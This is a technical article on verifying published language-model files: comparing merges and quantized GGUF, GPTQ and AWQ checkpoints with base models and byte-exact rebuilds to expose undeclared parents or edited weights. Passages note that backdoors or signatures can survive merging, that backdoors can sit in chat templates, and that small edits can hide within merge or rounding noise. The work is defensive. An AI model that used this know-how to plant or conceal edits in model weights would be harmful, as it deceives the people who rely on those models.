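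Yadav and colleagues suggest a density of 20% when there is no data for tuning, because keeping only the largest 20% of changes in each task vector barely reduced the performance of their eleven fine-tuned models. If the positions of the largest changes were independent across three parents, a merge at that density would leave 0.8³, or 51%, of the weights at their base values. The true share is probably higher, because some weights tend to change more than others in any fine-tune. Hugging Face's TIES example uses 50% instead.

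TIES involves no random choices. An examiner with the same parents and settings can repeat the merge, apart from small differences in floating-point arithmetic.

### DARE

DARE, defined in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu et al., 2023), drops changes at random instead of by size. It sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p, then divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. From here on, p is this drop probability, so the density is 1 − p. At a density of 0.6, a change of +0.003 becomes either 0 or +0.005.

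The division preserves the average. For a change δ, the expected result is

(1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) + p × 0 = δ

The expected square is (1 − p) × δ²/(1 − p)², or δ²/(1 − p). Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance:

δ²/(1 − p) − δ² = δ² × p/(1 − p)

DARE therefore adds noise with a standard deviation of |δ| × √(p/(1 − p)). The standard deviation is 0.82 times the size of the change at a density of 0.6 and three times at a density of 0.1.

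The model can tolerate this noise because each output of a layer is a sum over thousands of weights, and the errors partly cancel. Yu and colleagues dropped 90% of the changes in WizardMath-7B, a model fine-tuned for mathematics. Each layer's outputs kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 to those of the original model with the division, compared with about 0.68 without it. Larger models tolerated more dropping. With 99% of the changes dropped, a 70-billion-weight version still worked well, while the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions failed.

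Merging tools apply DARE to each parent separately, then combine the results. In mergekit, dare_linear adds them together, and dare_ties also elects signs as TIES does.

Two correct runs of the same DARE merge can differ substantially because each drops different entries. For a single parent at a density of 0.6, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.15 times the original change (√2 × 0.82). The cosine similarity between the two residuals equals the density, so it is only about 0.6. A rebuild is therefore a weak reference for such a merge unless the examiner can reproduce the publisher's random draws.

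| Method | Change to a weight | Weights left at the base value | Can a rebuild match closely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear averaging, task arithmetic | Weighted sum of the parents' changes | Those that no parent changed | Yes |
| Slerp | Almost the same weighted sum | Almost the same ones | Yes |
| TIES | Mean of the large changes that agree in sign | Those that every parent trimmed | Yes |
| DARE | Combination of randomly kept, enlarged changes | Those whose change DARE dropped for every parent | Only with the same random draws |

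### What a merge looks like against the base

Yu and colleagues sampled a tenth of the task vector of WizardLM-13B, a fine-tune of Llama-2-13B. About 80% of the changes were between −0.0016 and +0.0016, and the largest was 0.048. The middle of the distribution fits a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.00125. The maximum of 1.3 billion values drawn from that curve would be near 0.008, so the task vector has a much heavier tail.

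DARE makes the tail even heavier. Kurtosis, a common measure of how much of a distribution lies in extreme values, is 3 for a bell curve. If a parent's changes followed a bell curve, DARE would raise their kurtosis to 3 divided by the density, which is 5 at a density of 0.6 and 30 at 0.1. Mixing several parents brings the kurtosis back towards 3. At a density of 0.1, WizardLM's largest change would grow from 0.048 to 0.48 before the merge scaled it down. An examiner could easily mistake a few weights that far from the base, surrounded by unchanged weights, for a deliberate edit.

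Exact zeros are also common in legitimate merges. With three parents and a density of 0.53, as in another Hugging Face example, DARE leaves about 10% of weights at the base value (0.47³). Some zeros exist before merging. In llama-2-13b-code-alpaca, a fine-tune for programming, at least 60% of the sampled changes were zero, probably because 16-bit storage had rounded small changes away. A sparse residual therefore doesn't prove that someone edited selected weights, or even that they used TIES or DARE.

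The size of a residual also depends on which base model is subtracted. WizardCoder-Python-13B is a fine-tune of a CodeLlama model, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of programming-related text. WizardCoder's 90th-percentile weight change is 0.00018 against CodeLlama and 0.038 against Llama 2, about 210 times as large, because the difference from Llama 2 mostly comes from Meta's extra training.

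Fine-tuning usually changed every layer of the parents, so the residual of an ordinary merge is also spread over every layer. This distinguishes the merge from an edit confined to one tensor, but not from further fine-tuning. Bin Adil and Aamir suggest that DARE noise can be distinguished from later training because it should be heavy-tailed and correlate, weight by weight, with the parents' changes, while later training should not. They have not yet built this test into their tool.

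### What a merge can carry or conceal

A merge can inherit a parent's abilities almost intact. Yu and colleagues used task arithmetic to merge WizardLM-13B, which scored 2.2% on a set of school mathematics problems, with WizardMath-13B, which scored 64.2%. The merged model scored 66.3%. A merge can also inherit unwanted traits. The Hugging Face tutorial warns that its own merge, Marcoro14-7B-slerp, is probably contaminated, because some of its ancestors may have been trained on the test questions used to rank models on a public leaderboard.

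Hidden behaviour can also survive merging. In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited one layer of a model so that its answers to ordinary questions encoded an owner's signature. They then merged it with another fine-tune using TIES, with and without DARE. They recovered the signature from every merge of all three models they tested, even when the edited model had only 20% of the weighting. Their error-correcting code tolerates up to 8 wrong symbols out of 24, so some of the edited answers may still have been lost. Most of the older fingerprints they tested failed after the same merges. Survival evidently depends on how the edit was made, so an examiner cannot assume that merging removes a backdoor.

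As with a harmful base, a rebuild reproduces whatever a parent contained, so the examiner has to check each parent separately.

Rebuilding a merge from its declared recipe can reveal an undeclared parent. Suppose a publisher declares an equal mixture of models A and B but actually uses 45% of each and 10% of model C. If the three task vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and the merge uses linear averaging, the published file would differ from the rebuild by a vector of length 0.12. This would be noticeable, since a correctly declared merge should match the rebuild apart from rounding.

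With DARE at a density of 0.6, even an accurately described file differs by about 0.82 from a rebuild with different random draws. The file containing model C would differ from the rebuild by slightly less, about 0.79, because spreading the mixture over three models reduces the noise, so the total difference would not reveal model C. An examiner who suspected model C could still look for its task vector in the residual, since the noise averages out over millions of weights, but this test requires a specific model to look for.

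The same noise can hide a small edit made after the merge. But if the two parents and the settings are known, DARE can produce at most four values for each weight: the base value, the base plus A's enlarged change, the base plus B's, or the base plus both. A weight that matches none of them did not come from the declared merge. This check follows from the formula and would need testing on real files. Rounding will limit it, because BF16 values near 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart. Many fine-tuning changes are no larger than that, so the four possible values often round to one or two.

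### What mergekit records

Mergekit users describe a merge in a short text file called the configuration. According to the tool's manual, Arcee's *mergekit*, the main fields are the merge method, the input models or slices of their layers, the base model, parameters such as density and mixing proportions, the number type, the tokenizer and the chat template. The publisher can set a parameter for the whole merge or only for particular models, layers or tensor names. A complete configuration therefore plays the same role for a merge as the per-tensor recipe does for a quantized file.

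The tokenizer setting can change the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If the publisher combines vocabularies, mergekit adds rows, and a token can end up in a different row than in the base. When a parent lacks a token, mergekit uses the base's row for it. If the base lacks the token too, mergekit uses the row from the only model that has it, or an average if several do. The examiner should match embedding rows by token instead of by position.

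The record has several gaps. The tool writes a model card for the merge, but the publisher can edit or replace the card, or change the weights afterwards. Hugging Face's example configurations name the parents' repositories without a version or hash, so a parent may have changed or disappeared since the merge. Arcee does not list a random seed among the main fields, though some published configurations include one.

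A configuration may also cover only the last of several merges. In Hugging Face's DARE example, two of the three parent models are themselves merges, judging by their names. Recent versions of mergekit can describe several stages in one file, but this helps only if the same person made all the merges and published that file.

### Merges that stack layers

Mergekit's passthrough method copies whole layers from one or more models and stacks them into a deeper model, without doing any arithmetic on the weights. Goliath-120B, for example, consists of layers from two Llama 2 models with 70 billion weights each. People often call these stacked models frankenmerges.

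The merge in the Hugging Face tutorial has all 32 layers of one Mistral-7B fine-tune followed by the last eight layers of another, for a total of 40 layers and 8.99 billion weights. Counting from zero, its layers 32 to 39 are layers 24 to 31 of the second model, so an examiner who matches tensors by name will find nothing in the base to compare them with. If the publisher inserts copied layers in the middle, every later layer gets a higher number. Layer 20 of the merge might be layer 16 of a parent, and comparing it with layer 20 of the base could make the two models look unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool does not calculate mixing proportions when the number of layers has changed.

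The examiner can instead compare each layer of the merge with every layer of each candidate parent. In the 40-layer example, the two parents have 64 layers in total, so there are 40 × 64 = 2,560 pairs to compare. Passthrough only copies tensors, so if the number type has not changed, each tensor should be identical to one in a parent, and the examiner can find the match by comparing hashes of the tensor data. Once the layers are aligned, an edit is therefore easier to find in a stacked model than in an averaged one.

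Two common additions, further training and new tensors, weaken this check. SOLAR-10.7B's developers trained the model further after stacking its layers, so its tensors no longer match the originals exactly. Another mergekit script combines several models into a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token to only some of its parts. The tensors that choose those parts have no counterpart in any parent, and the script can fill them with random numbers.

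## Putting two checkpoints in the same form, and what calculation says stays visible

An examiner can subtract one checkpoint from another only if the same position holds the same weight in both. Converters rename tensors, reorder rows and change number types, and quantizers replace weights with codes. The examiner has to match the tensors, undo the converter's changes, dequantize, and undo any AWQ scaling before subtracting. A mistake at any step can leave a large residual that editing did not cause. Once the two files are in the same form, the examiner can calculate how large the residual should be if nobody edited the weights, and which edits should stand out from it.

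### Matching names and shapes

The same tensor can have a different name in each file. For example, llama.cpp's instructions for adding a model map the GPT-2 name "transformer.h.10.ln_1" to "blk.10.attn_norm". The published GPT-2 file leaves out the "transformer." prefix, and a missing prefix is enough to make every tensor look unmatched. mlab-sh's *assay*, an open-source scanner for model files, removes such prefixes. In its example comparison of GPT-2 with DialoGPT, a version fine-tuned for conversation, it stripped the prefix from 160 names and paired all 160 tensors. Bin Adil and Aamir instead assign each tensor a role, such as attention query or input norm, and match tensors by role and layer.

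Tensor shapes need the same care, because GGUF lists dimensions in the opposite order from safetensors. A 4096 × 14,336 tensor in one file appears as 14,336 × 4096 in the other, although the values are in the same order.

A tensor may appear in only one checkpoint for a harmless reason. Many models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens, and some files store it twice while others store it once. But quantization software can also lose part of a model without reporting an error. The usual loading function creates only the tensors that its model class defines, so an extra prediction head in the original checkpoint may never reach the quantizer. Aleada's *Does this pack keep what it claims?*, a browser tool that checks a model's headers and settings, looks for such losses. The examiner should list every unmatched tensor before going on, because subtraction can't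 compare a tensor that exists on only one side.

### Undoing the converter's rewrites

The row reordering in Llama-family models comes from rotary position embedding, which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers. Hugging Face's layout puts the two members of a pair half a head apart, and GGUF puts them side by side. In an attention head with 128 rows, GGUF stores Hugging Face's rows in the order 0, 64, 1, 65 and so on. To undo this, the examiner takes each head's even-numbered positions first and then its odd-numbered ones. Key tensors often have fewer heads than query tensors, so the examiner has to use each tensor's own head count.

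Each quantized GGUF block lies within a single row, so reordering rows moves the codes and their scales together, and the examiner can undo the reordering before or after dequantizing. llama.cpp's *convert : apply Q/K RoPE permutation in NVFP4 repack path* corrected a converter that had skipped the reordering for NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point type from NVIDIA. Models converted that way produced gibberish. Undoing the missing reordering would scramble their rows and make the comparison misleading. If the query and key tensors look unrelated to the base while everything else matches, the examiner should compare them both with and without undoing the reordering.

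Some converters change values as well as positions. llama.cpp adds 1 to every norm weight when it converts Gemma 2, as kitaekatt explains in a 2026 fix for vLLM, a program for serving models. vLLM's code was written for the original values, so it produced gibberish from these files until the fix subtracted the 1. NVIDIA's Nemotron models need the same correction.

For an exact comparison, adding 1 to the base's norm weights is safer than subtracting 1 from the converted file's. Adding 1 to a very small 32-bit number can discard its last digits, and subtracting 1 afterwards does not restore them. Applying each known rewrite to the base, with the same arithmetic the converter used, reproduces those losses.

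The converter for MaxText, Google's library for training language models, also places rotary pairs side by side. It multiplies certain weights by 1/√d, where d is the number of rows in an attention head, and converts the result back to the original number type. For d = 64, the factor is 1/8, which changes only a binary number's exponent, so the result is normally exact. For d = 128, the factor is about 0.088, and converting back rounds the weights again.

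### Which casts are exact

A cast changes a number's type. Whether it preserves the value depends on how many bits each type gives to the number's digits and to its exponent, which sets the range. F32 has 24 significant binary digits, F16 has 11 and BF16 has 8. BF16 has the same exponent range as F32, while F16's is much narrower.

| Cast | Effect on the value |
|---|---|
| BF16 to F32 | Exact |
| F16 to F32 | Exact |
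| F32 to BF16 | Rounds by up to about 0.4% |
| F16 to BF16 | Rounds by up to about 0.4% |
| F32 to F16 | Rounds by up to about 0.05%, with larger relative errors below 0.00006; overflows beyond about 65,504 |
| BF16 to F16 | Exact from about 0.000008 to 65,504; rounds smaller values and overflows on larger ones |

Overflow is easy to notice because it turns a weight into infinity, but underflow is harder to notice. F16 rounds weights with magnitudes below about 0.00000003 to zero, and somewhat larger ones to the nearest multiple of 0.00000006.

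This matters for conversions from BF16 checkpoints to F16 GGUF files. If a tensor's weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 3 in 10,000 are too small for an exact cast. The cast changes each of these by at most 0.00000003, far too little to affect the model but enough to break a byte-for-byte match with the base. But the cast gives the same result every time, so the examiner only has to repeat it. When Liu and Tsai repeated one publisher's conversion with a newer version of the converter, the tensor data matched exactly and only the metadata changed.

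### Unpacking the codes

Every GGUF type packs a fixed number of weights into a fixed number of bytes, so a program can find and dequantize any part of a tensor without reading the rest. Bin Adil and Aamir needed only 149 MB of a 4.4 GB Mistral-7B file for their comparison. The dequantized weights should stay in 32-bit numbers, because saving them at 16 bits would round them again.

Comparing dequantized weights as well as stored bytes is useful because the bytes can differ even when the weights are the same. Liu and Tsai found that ARM and x86 processors had written different codes in Q8_0 blocks of zeros. The scale of such a block is zero, so every code in it dequantizes to zero.

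GPTQ and AWQ files usually pack eight 4-bit codes into each 32-bit integer, sometimes in an interleaved order, and keep the scales and zero values in separate tensors. GPTQ files may also include a group index that records which scale belongs to each column. Tensor names can be misleading. Aleada's *How much of this pack is actually 4-bit?*, another header-reading tool, originally recognised quantized tensors by name. Its developers then checked the output of nine quantization tools and found that many store codes under the plain name "weight", which made quantized files look like full precision. The tool now uses number type instead, since a tensor of 8-bit or 32-bit integers cannot be full precision. Repository names can also mislead, as with one Qwen3-VL file that has "AWQ-4bit" in its name but declares a different format, compressed-tensors, in its settings.

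Software support for quantized formats is uneven. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads safetensors and all GGUF types, but it gives no result for packed GPTQ and AWQ tensors. mlab-sh's tool dequantizes Q8_0 and four older 4- and 5-bit GGUF types. For k-quants and i-quants, which include most popular GGUF files, it reports only the structure. It does not yet compare a quantized file's errors with its full-precision base, though this is on the project's roadmap. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the Transformers library dequantizes a GGUF file to 32 bits on loading and supports k-quants and many i-quants. For GPTQ and AWQ, an examiner may have to write the comparison code.

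### Undoing AWQ scaling

An AWQ file does not list each column's scaling factor s, but the examiner can calculate it. If the preceding operation is a norm, s is the base model's norm weight divided by the AWQ file's. In the earlier example, the norm weight fell from 0.8 to 0.4, so s is 2, and halving the stored weights in that column undoes the scaling.

The column itself gives a second estimate:

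s = Σ(ŵ × w) / Σw²

where w is a base weight, ŵ is the dequantized weight in the same position, and the sums run down the column. If rounding errors are about 10% as large as the weights, averaging over 4,096 rows reduces the random error in s to about 0.16% (10% divided by √4096). The norm ratio is accurate to about 0.05% in F16 and 0.4% in BF16.

If the two estimates differ by several percent, someone may have scaled the column without compensating in the norm, or changed the norm without scaling the column. When AWQ folds the factor into a weight matrix instead of a norm, both tensors are usually quantized, so the examiner has to compare two estimates and allow for more error. All of this follows from AWQ's definition, but on real files clipping will lower some column estimates slightly.

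### Subtracting

The usual summary of a residual is its relative size, which is the norm of the difference between two tensors divided by the norm of the reference tensor. A tensor's norm, or length, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

mlab-sh's examples show how the pattern across layers helps. GPT-2 and DialoGPT differed by between 0.14 and 0.21 in every layer, which is what fine-tuning the whole model should produce. In a second test, a script made a tampered copy of GPT-2 by scaling weights in layer 5 by a factor of 4, and only that layer stood out. When the tool examined GPT-2 on its own, it flagged layers 3 and 11, which are simply unusual in the original model. Both disappeared once there was a reference to subtract.

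The same examples show two ways to misread the results. Quadrupling a tensor changes it by three times its original length, but the tampered tensor's relative difference was only 0.75 because the tampered copy was used as the reference, so the tool divided by the enlarged tensor's length. In the DialoGPT comparison, one tensor had a relative difference of 1.46, but the tool flagged no layer. A layer's average can hide a large difference in one tensor, so an examiner should also look at the individual tensors.

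### Tensors that should match exactly

A tensor the quantizer skipped needs no tolerance for quantization. Once the examiner has repeated the declared casts and rewrites, the tensor should equal the base's at every weight. Any remaining difference means the description of the conversion is wrong or someone changed the tensor.

These tensors are a small part of most GGUF files. Mistral-7B's 65 norm tensors hold 266,240 weights, less than 0.004% of the model. They are still worth checking because one norm weight rescales an entire channel. GPTQ and AWQ files usually keep much more of the model at full precision. Aleada puts the embeddings, output head, norms and other unquantized parts at a fifth to two fifths of a file's bytes. Those parts contain roughly 6% to 15% of the weights if they take 16 bits per weight and the rest take a little over 4. The examiner can include AWQ norms in the exact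 check only after accounting for the scaling.

The examiner also needs to know which tensors the publisher meant to leave unquantized. The settings often list exclusions, but how they apply depends on the format. As Aleada explains, the entry "mtp" excludes a whole prediction head in AWQ, which matches that text anywhere in a tensor's name. In compressed-tensors, the same entry excludes nothing unless a module has exactly that name. An entry can also name something the model does not have. Llama models call their image-processing part "vision_tower", while Qwen calls it "visual", so an entry copied from one to the other excludes nothing. A tensor the publisher meant to preserve may then be quantized by accident, and the examiner will need to apply the ordinary rounding tolerance to it.

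One exact check doesn't require the base model. Casting BF16 to F32 adds sixteen zero bits to the end of each number. GGUF files normally store norms in F32, so if the original was BF16 and no rewrite applies, every norm weight should still end in sixteen zeros. A different ending shows that something besides the cast changed the number. Sixteen zeros don't show that the weights are unaltered, since an editor can easily round altered values to BF16 first.

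### What cosine similarity should be

For quantized tensors, the examiner can predict the similarity score from the size of the rounding error. Let w be the base tensor and e the error, so that the dequantized tensor is w + e. Let r be the length of e divided by the length of w. If the errors are unrelated to the weights, w · e is close to zero, and

cosine = w · (w + e) / (‖w‖ × ‖w + e‖) ≈ ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² × √(1 + r²)) = 1/√(1 + r²)

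For small errors this is close to 1 − r²/2. Weights average close to zero, so r is roughly the root-mean-square error in standard deviations, which is the step divided by √12. The median steps that Liu and Tsai measured give these predictions:

| Type | Step, in standard deviations | r | Predicted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K | 0.27 | 0.078 | 0.9970 |
| Q5_K | 0.13 | 0.038 | 0.9993 |
| Q6_K | 0.06 | 0.017 | 0.99985 |

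The scale search makes the errors slightly related to the weights, but this changes the Q4_K prediction only in the fifth decimal place. The mix of quantization types in a file matters more. If a fifth of the weights are Q6_K and the rest Q4_K, the prediction for the whole file rises to about 0.9975, close to the 0.998 that Bin Adil and Aamir measured on Mistral-7B.

Cosine similarity detects edits poorly. If an edit has relative size a and is unrelated to the rounding error, the formula becomes 1/√(1 + r² + a²). Bin Adil and Aamir report a cosine of 0.9998 between Llama-2-7B and Nous-Hermes, a light fine-tune, which corresponds to a = 0.02. Quantizing that fine-tune to Q4_K would give about 0.9968, compared with 0.9970 without the edit. Storing a few more tensors as Q6_K could change the cosine by more than that.

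### Why a rebuild shows more than the base

A rebuild shares the published file's rounding, so comparing the two removes most of this noise. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) uses this method on GGUF files that scored suspiciously badly on tests. For each of five such files, from the Qwen and Phi-3.5 families, the researchers downloaded the original checkpoint, converted it, quantized it at the same level and compared the rebuild's performance with the published file's. They did not rebuild two Llama 3.2 files, whose original checkpoint requires a licence agreement, so the cause of those failures stayed unknown. They used no importance matrix in the rebuilds because the published files' metadata recorded none. That is a reasonable first guess, but the publisher may still have used one, since llama.cpp has an option to hide the record, as Liu and Tsai point out.

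Even an edit much smaller than one quantization step can show up when the published file is compared with a rebuild. With a step of 0.02, the weight 0.131 from the earlier example rounds to 0.14. If someone lowers it by 0.002 before quantizing, it becomes 0.129 and rounds to 0.12. The published weight then differs from the rebuilt one by 0.02, ten times the edit.

Most weights are not so close to a boundary between codes. Boundaries are one step apart, so if a weight is equally likely to be anywhere between two of them, moving it by a small amount e takes it across one with probability

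P(code changes) = |e| / Δ

where Δ is the step. Changing every weight by 0.001 would therefore change about 5% of the codes, or 50,000 in every million. Against the base, the same edit raises the mean squared difference by only 3%, from 0.0000333 to 0.0000343, which an examiner could easily put down to a different importance matrix. Against an exact rebuild, the expected number of changed codes is zero.

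An edit that changes no codes or scales leaves no trace in the quantized file. In principle, an exact rebuild therefore reveals every edit the publisher made before quantizing that is still present in the file, but in practice this depends on reproducing the scales. Editing a block's largest weight can change the block's scale, which slightly shifts all of its dequantized weights. A different importance matrix or processor can have the same effect without any editing. Counting changed scales and changed codes separately helps prevent a few shifted blocks from looking like thousands of edited weights.

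If the importance matrix is missing, the examiner can round the base weights using the scales in the published file. llama.cpp's k-quant routine picks the nearest code after it fixes the scales, so a file that was quantized from the base weights should contain the same codes, apart from rare ties. This checks only the codes, because it assumes the published scales are correct.

Rebuilding is less useful for GPTQ. A small edit to an early column changes its rounding error, which GPTQ passes on to later columns. This can change the codes of weights that were not edited. Using different sample text has a similar effect. The formula for changed codes therefore does not apply.

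### Finding a pattern too faint to see in single weights

Without a close rebuild, the examiner has to find the edit within the rounding noise, which can be done if the edit repeats one pattern across many rows. A matrix whose rows are all multiples of one row has rank one. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its singular values measure their strengths. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses little compute, adds a small number of rank-one matrices to each matrix it changes.

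If the rounding errors in a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix are independent and have root-mean-square size s, the error matrix has a total length (Frobenius norm) of 4096s. That length is spread over 4,096 singular directions, and the largest singular value is only about 2 × √4096 × s = 128s.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved what happens to the largest singular value when someone adds a few fixed patterns to a large random matrix. For a square matrix with n rows and one added pattern of length k, it approaches

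k + ns²/k if k is greater than s√n, and 2s√n otherwise.

With n = 4096, the threshold s√n is 64s. An edit of length 256s gives 256s + 16s = 272s, more than twice the strongest noise pattern. The table applies the formula to several edits, and its last column gives the cosine similarity between the edit's row pattern and the pattern the examiner recovers.

| Length of the edit | Added to the squared difference | Largest singular value | Similarity of recovered pattern |
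|---|---|---|---|
| 64s | 0.02% | 128s | None |
| 96s | 0.05% | 139s | 0.75 |
| 128s | 0.10% | 160s | 0.87 |
| 256s | 0.39% | 272s | 0.97 |

These figures are calculated, not measured on a model, and they show how much an overall score can miss. Spread over the whole matrix, the edit of length 256s raises the squared difference by 0.4% and moves a typical weight by s/16, less than 2% of a quantization step, so no single weight would look odd. Comparison with an exact rebuild would show that the same edit changed about 1% of the codes (roughly 190,000), if the pattern's values follow a bell curve.

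The spectral test is poor at detecting edits confined to a few weights. A change to one weight is a rank-one pattern, but a 4-bit code can move by at most 15 steps, or about 52s, which is below the threshold. The half-step rule or a rebuild would catch that change far more easily. The spectral test can also miss a full fine-tune that spreads its effect over many weak patterns.

Unlike the noise in this example, real quantization noise is stronger in some parts of a matrix than others, because step sizes vary between blocks. Suppose a tenth of the rows have errors of size 3s and the rest have errors of size s. The noisier rows alone have a largest singular value of about 3s × (√4096 + √410), or 253s, so an edit of length 256s would no longer stand out clearly.

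The scale search minimises squared error, which tends to make the dequantized weights slightly too small and leaves a faint negative copy of the base matrix in the residual. For Q4_K the copy is about 0.6% as strong as the base (r²). By the formula above, this copy could produce its own peak if one pattern accounts for more than about 4% of the base matrix's squared length. An examiner can check for this by comparing the peak's pattern with the strongest patterns in the base.

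GPTQ's errors are the least independent. It uses the same input statistics for every row, so errors in different rows line up in the same directions. This can create large singular values even in a file that has only been quantized.

For real files, the examiner should therefore use a measured background instead of the theoretical 128s. To measure it, the examiner quantizes the claimed base by the declared method, subtracts the base, and finds the largest singular value of the residual. The rebuild does not have to reproduce every code in the publisher's file, but its steps and input statistics should be similar.

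## Rebuilding published GGUF files

The strictest test of a quantized checkpoint is to rerun the declared quantization and require every tensor to match the published file byte for byte. Liu and Tsai ran this test on published GGUF files and traced most of the failures to details the publisher left out.

### Comparing tensor hashes

An examiner can rebuild a quantized GGUF file and check it in four steps:

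1. Download the published quantized file, the publisher's full-precision GGUF file and the importance matrix, if there is one.
2. Compile the release of llama.cpp that the publisher used.
3. Quantize the full-precision file with the same importance matrix and the same type for each tensor.
4. Hash each tensor's data in both files and compare the hashes by tensor name.

llama.cpp includes a tool for the last step, which llama.cpp's *llama-gguf-hash* documents. The tool calculates one hash for each tensor and one for all the tensor data together, and it can check another copy against a saved list of these hashes. A mismatch therefore leads the examiner to a particular tensor. The default hash, xxh64, is fast and catches accidental changes. An examiner looking for deliberate edits should choose SHA-256, because it is designed to stop anyone from constructing different data with the same hash.

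Tensor hashes cover only the tensors, not the rest of the file. Liu and Tsai cite two studies in which researchers planted backdoors in a model's chat template without changing its weights, so the examiner has to compare the template and other metadata separately.

### Eight files from one publisher

Liu and Tsai rebuilt files from four repositories by bartowski: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the 0.8B, 2B and 4B versions of Qwen3.5. These repositories are unusually well documented. Each offers a full-precision GGUF file, an importance matrix, and a model card (the documentation page) that names the llama.cpp release bartowski used. Liu and Tsai rebuilt the Q4_K_M and Q8_0 files from each repository, once on a Linux PC with an x86 processor and once on a recent Mac with an arm64 processor.

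They first rebuilt the files using only the information on the model card and llama.cpp's standard settings for each quantization type. No Q4_K_M file matched on either machine. Of the eight files, only the Q8_0 version of Qwen2.5-7B matched.

They then added the per-tensor recipe and a compiler setting that controls how the program rounds certain calculations, both missing from the cards. The table shows how many tensors matched exactly.

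| File | Tensors | Card only, x86 | With recipe, x86 | With recipe, arm64 | With recipe and compiler setting, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
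| Qwen3.5-2B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

On x86, 7 of the 8 files matched, and on arm64, 5 of 8 did. In two of the three arm64 failures, the only tensor that differed contains the blocks of zeros that ARM and x86 processors encode differently without changing the weights. Comparing dequantized weights instead of bytes would bring the arm64 total to 7 of 8 as well.

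All eight files come from a publisher who discloses more than most, so 7 of 8 is close to a best case.

### The recipe behind a type name

The Qwen3.5 models combine ordinary attention with state-space layers, which carry information forward in a running summary of the text. In the Q4_K_M files, bartowski kept the state-space tensors at F32 and stored some other tensors as Q5_K, Q6_K or Q8_0. Between 75 and 100 tensors, depending on the model, have different types than they would under llama.cpp's standard Q4_K_M settings, but the model card lists only the name "Q4_K_M".

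An examiner can still recover the recipe, because every GGUF file's header lists each tensor's type. Liu and Tsai rebuilt all 23 quantized versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B on x86. None matched when they used the type name on the card, but all 23 did when they copied the types from each file's header.

They found the same pattern in IBM's granite-4.2-3b, which has a different architecture and was quantized by bartowski with a newer release. In the Q4_K_M file, 263 of the 363 tensors matched with the standard settings, and all 363 matched with the recipe. For this model, the recipe gave the attention tensors extra precision. The Q8_0 file matched using the model card alone.

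Custom recipes are becoming more common. The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running models on a budget, describes tools that choose a quantization type for each layer to reach a target file size. MagicQuant, a tool for building mixed files, reads the tensor types from existing GGUF files and exports an exact list of the tensor types in the files it makes. A publisher could put such a list on the model card.

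If the examiner copies the recipe from the file under examination, the rebuild does not test the publisher's choice of precision for each tensor. The recipe cannot bring in altered weights, because the values in the rebuild still come from the full-precision file. But if the publisher stored an important tensor at a damagingly low precision, the rebuild would repeat that choice and match. The examiner should therefore also check the list of types for such choices.

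### Why the compiler changes the weights

Computers normally calculate a × b + c in two steps, rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition. Many processors also have a fused multiply-add (FMA) instruction, which does both operations and rounds only once. *-ffp-contract=fast* (kristerw, 2021) explains that skipping the first rounding changes the result for some inputs.

For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. If the computer multiplies and subtracts in separate steps, it rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting and gets 0.01. With FMA, it rounds only after subtracting and gets 0.0088.

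Compilers can automatically replace a multiplication and an addition with an FMA, which is called floating-point contraction. GCC does this by default for C++ and for its own dialect of C. As kristerw notes, the result can also depend on unrelated parts of the program, because a change elsewhere may lead the compiler to arrange the code differently.

This has caused trouble outside AI. 3GPP's *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour* reports that a speech codec stopped giving bit-exact output after the Clang compiler began contracting by default. One of the two proposed fixes was the flag "-ffp-contract=off", which Liu and Tsai used for their rebuilds. The other was to compile it for x86.

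In llama.cpp, contraction affects the search for each block's scale. When two candidate scales are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one the search selects, and therefore the block's weights.

Liu and Tsai tested this by quantizing one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B to four types without an importance matrix. They used an x86 and an arm64 machine, each with default settings and with floating-point contraction disabled (`-ffp-contract=off`). Each of the 16 combinations gave identical bytes in all ten runs, so the quantizer itself is not random. With default settings, the two machines produced different Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M and IQ4_XS files, and only Q8_0, which has no such search, matched. With contraction disabled, all four types matched across the machines.

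The default x86 build already matched the uncontracted one because llama.cpp compiled its quantization code for the most basic x86 processors, which lack FMA. All arm64 processors have FMA, so the setting mattered only on the Mac in the Qwen3.5 trial.

Contraction changed 0.22% of the weights in the Q4_K_M file and 0.056% in the Q5_K_M file. In the cross-machine comparison, the bytes that store block scales differed most often, at about 1.2 in 1,000. Bytes that store codes differed about a third as often, but made up 73% of all differing bytes because there are many more of them. The metadata was identical.

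The share of differing bytes grew with model size across versions with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. For the two larger models, Liu and Tsai compared contracted and uncontracted builds on one Mac instead of on two machines. The two methods gave exactly the same result for the smallest model, so the shortcut is reasonable.

Projects that rebuild ordinary software have largely solved a similar problem. Debian, a Linux distribution, can reproduce over 96% of its packages byte for byte. Much of the variation in software packages comes from timestamps and file paths, which can be standardised when comparing packages. In a GGUF file, the variation is in the weights, so the publisher has to either record the build settings or use settings that give the same result everywhere.

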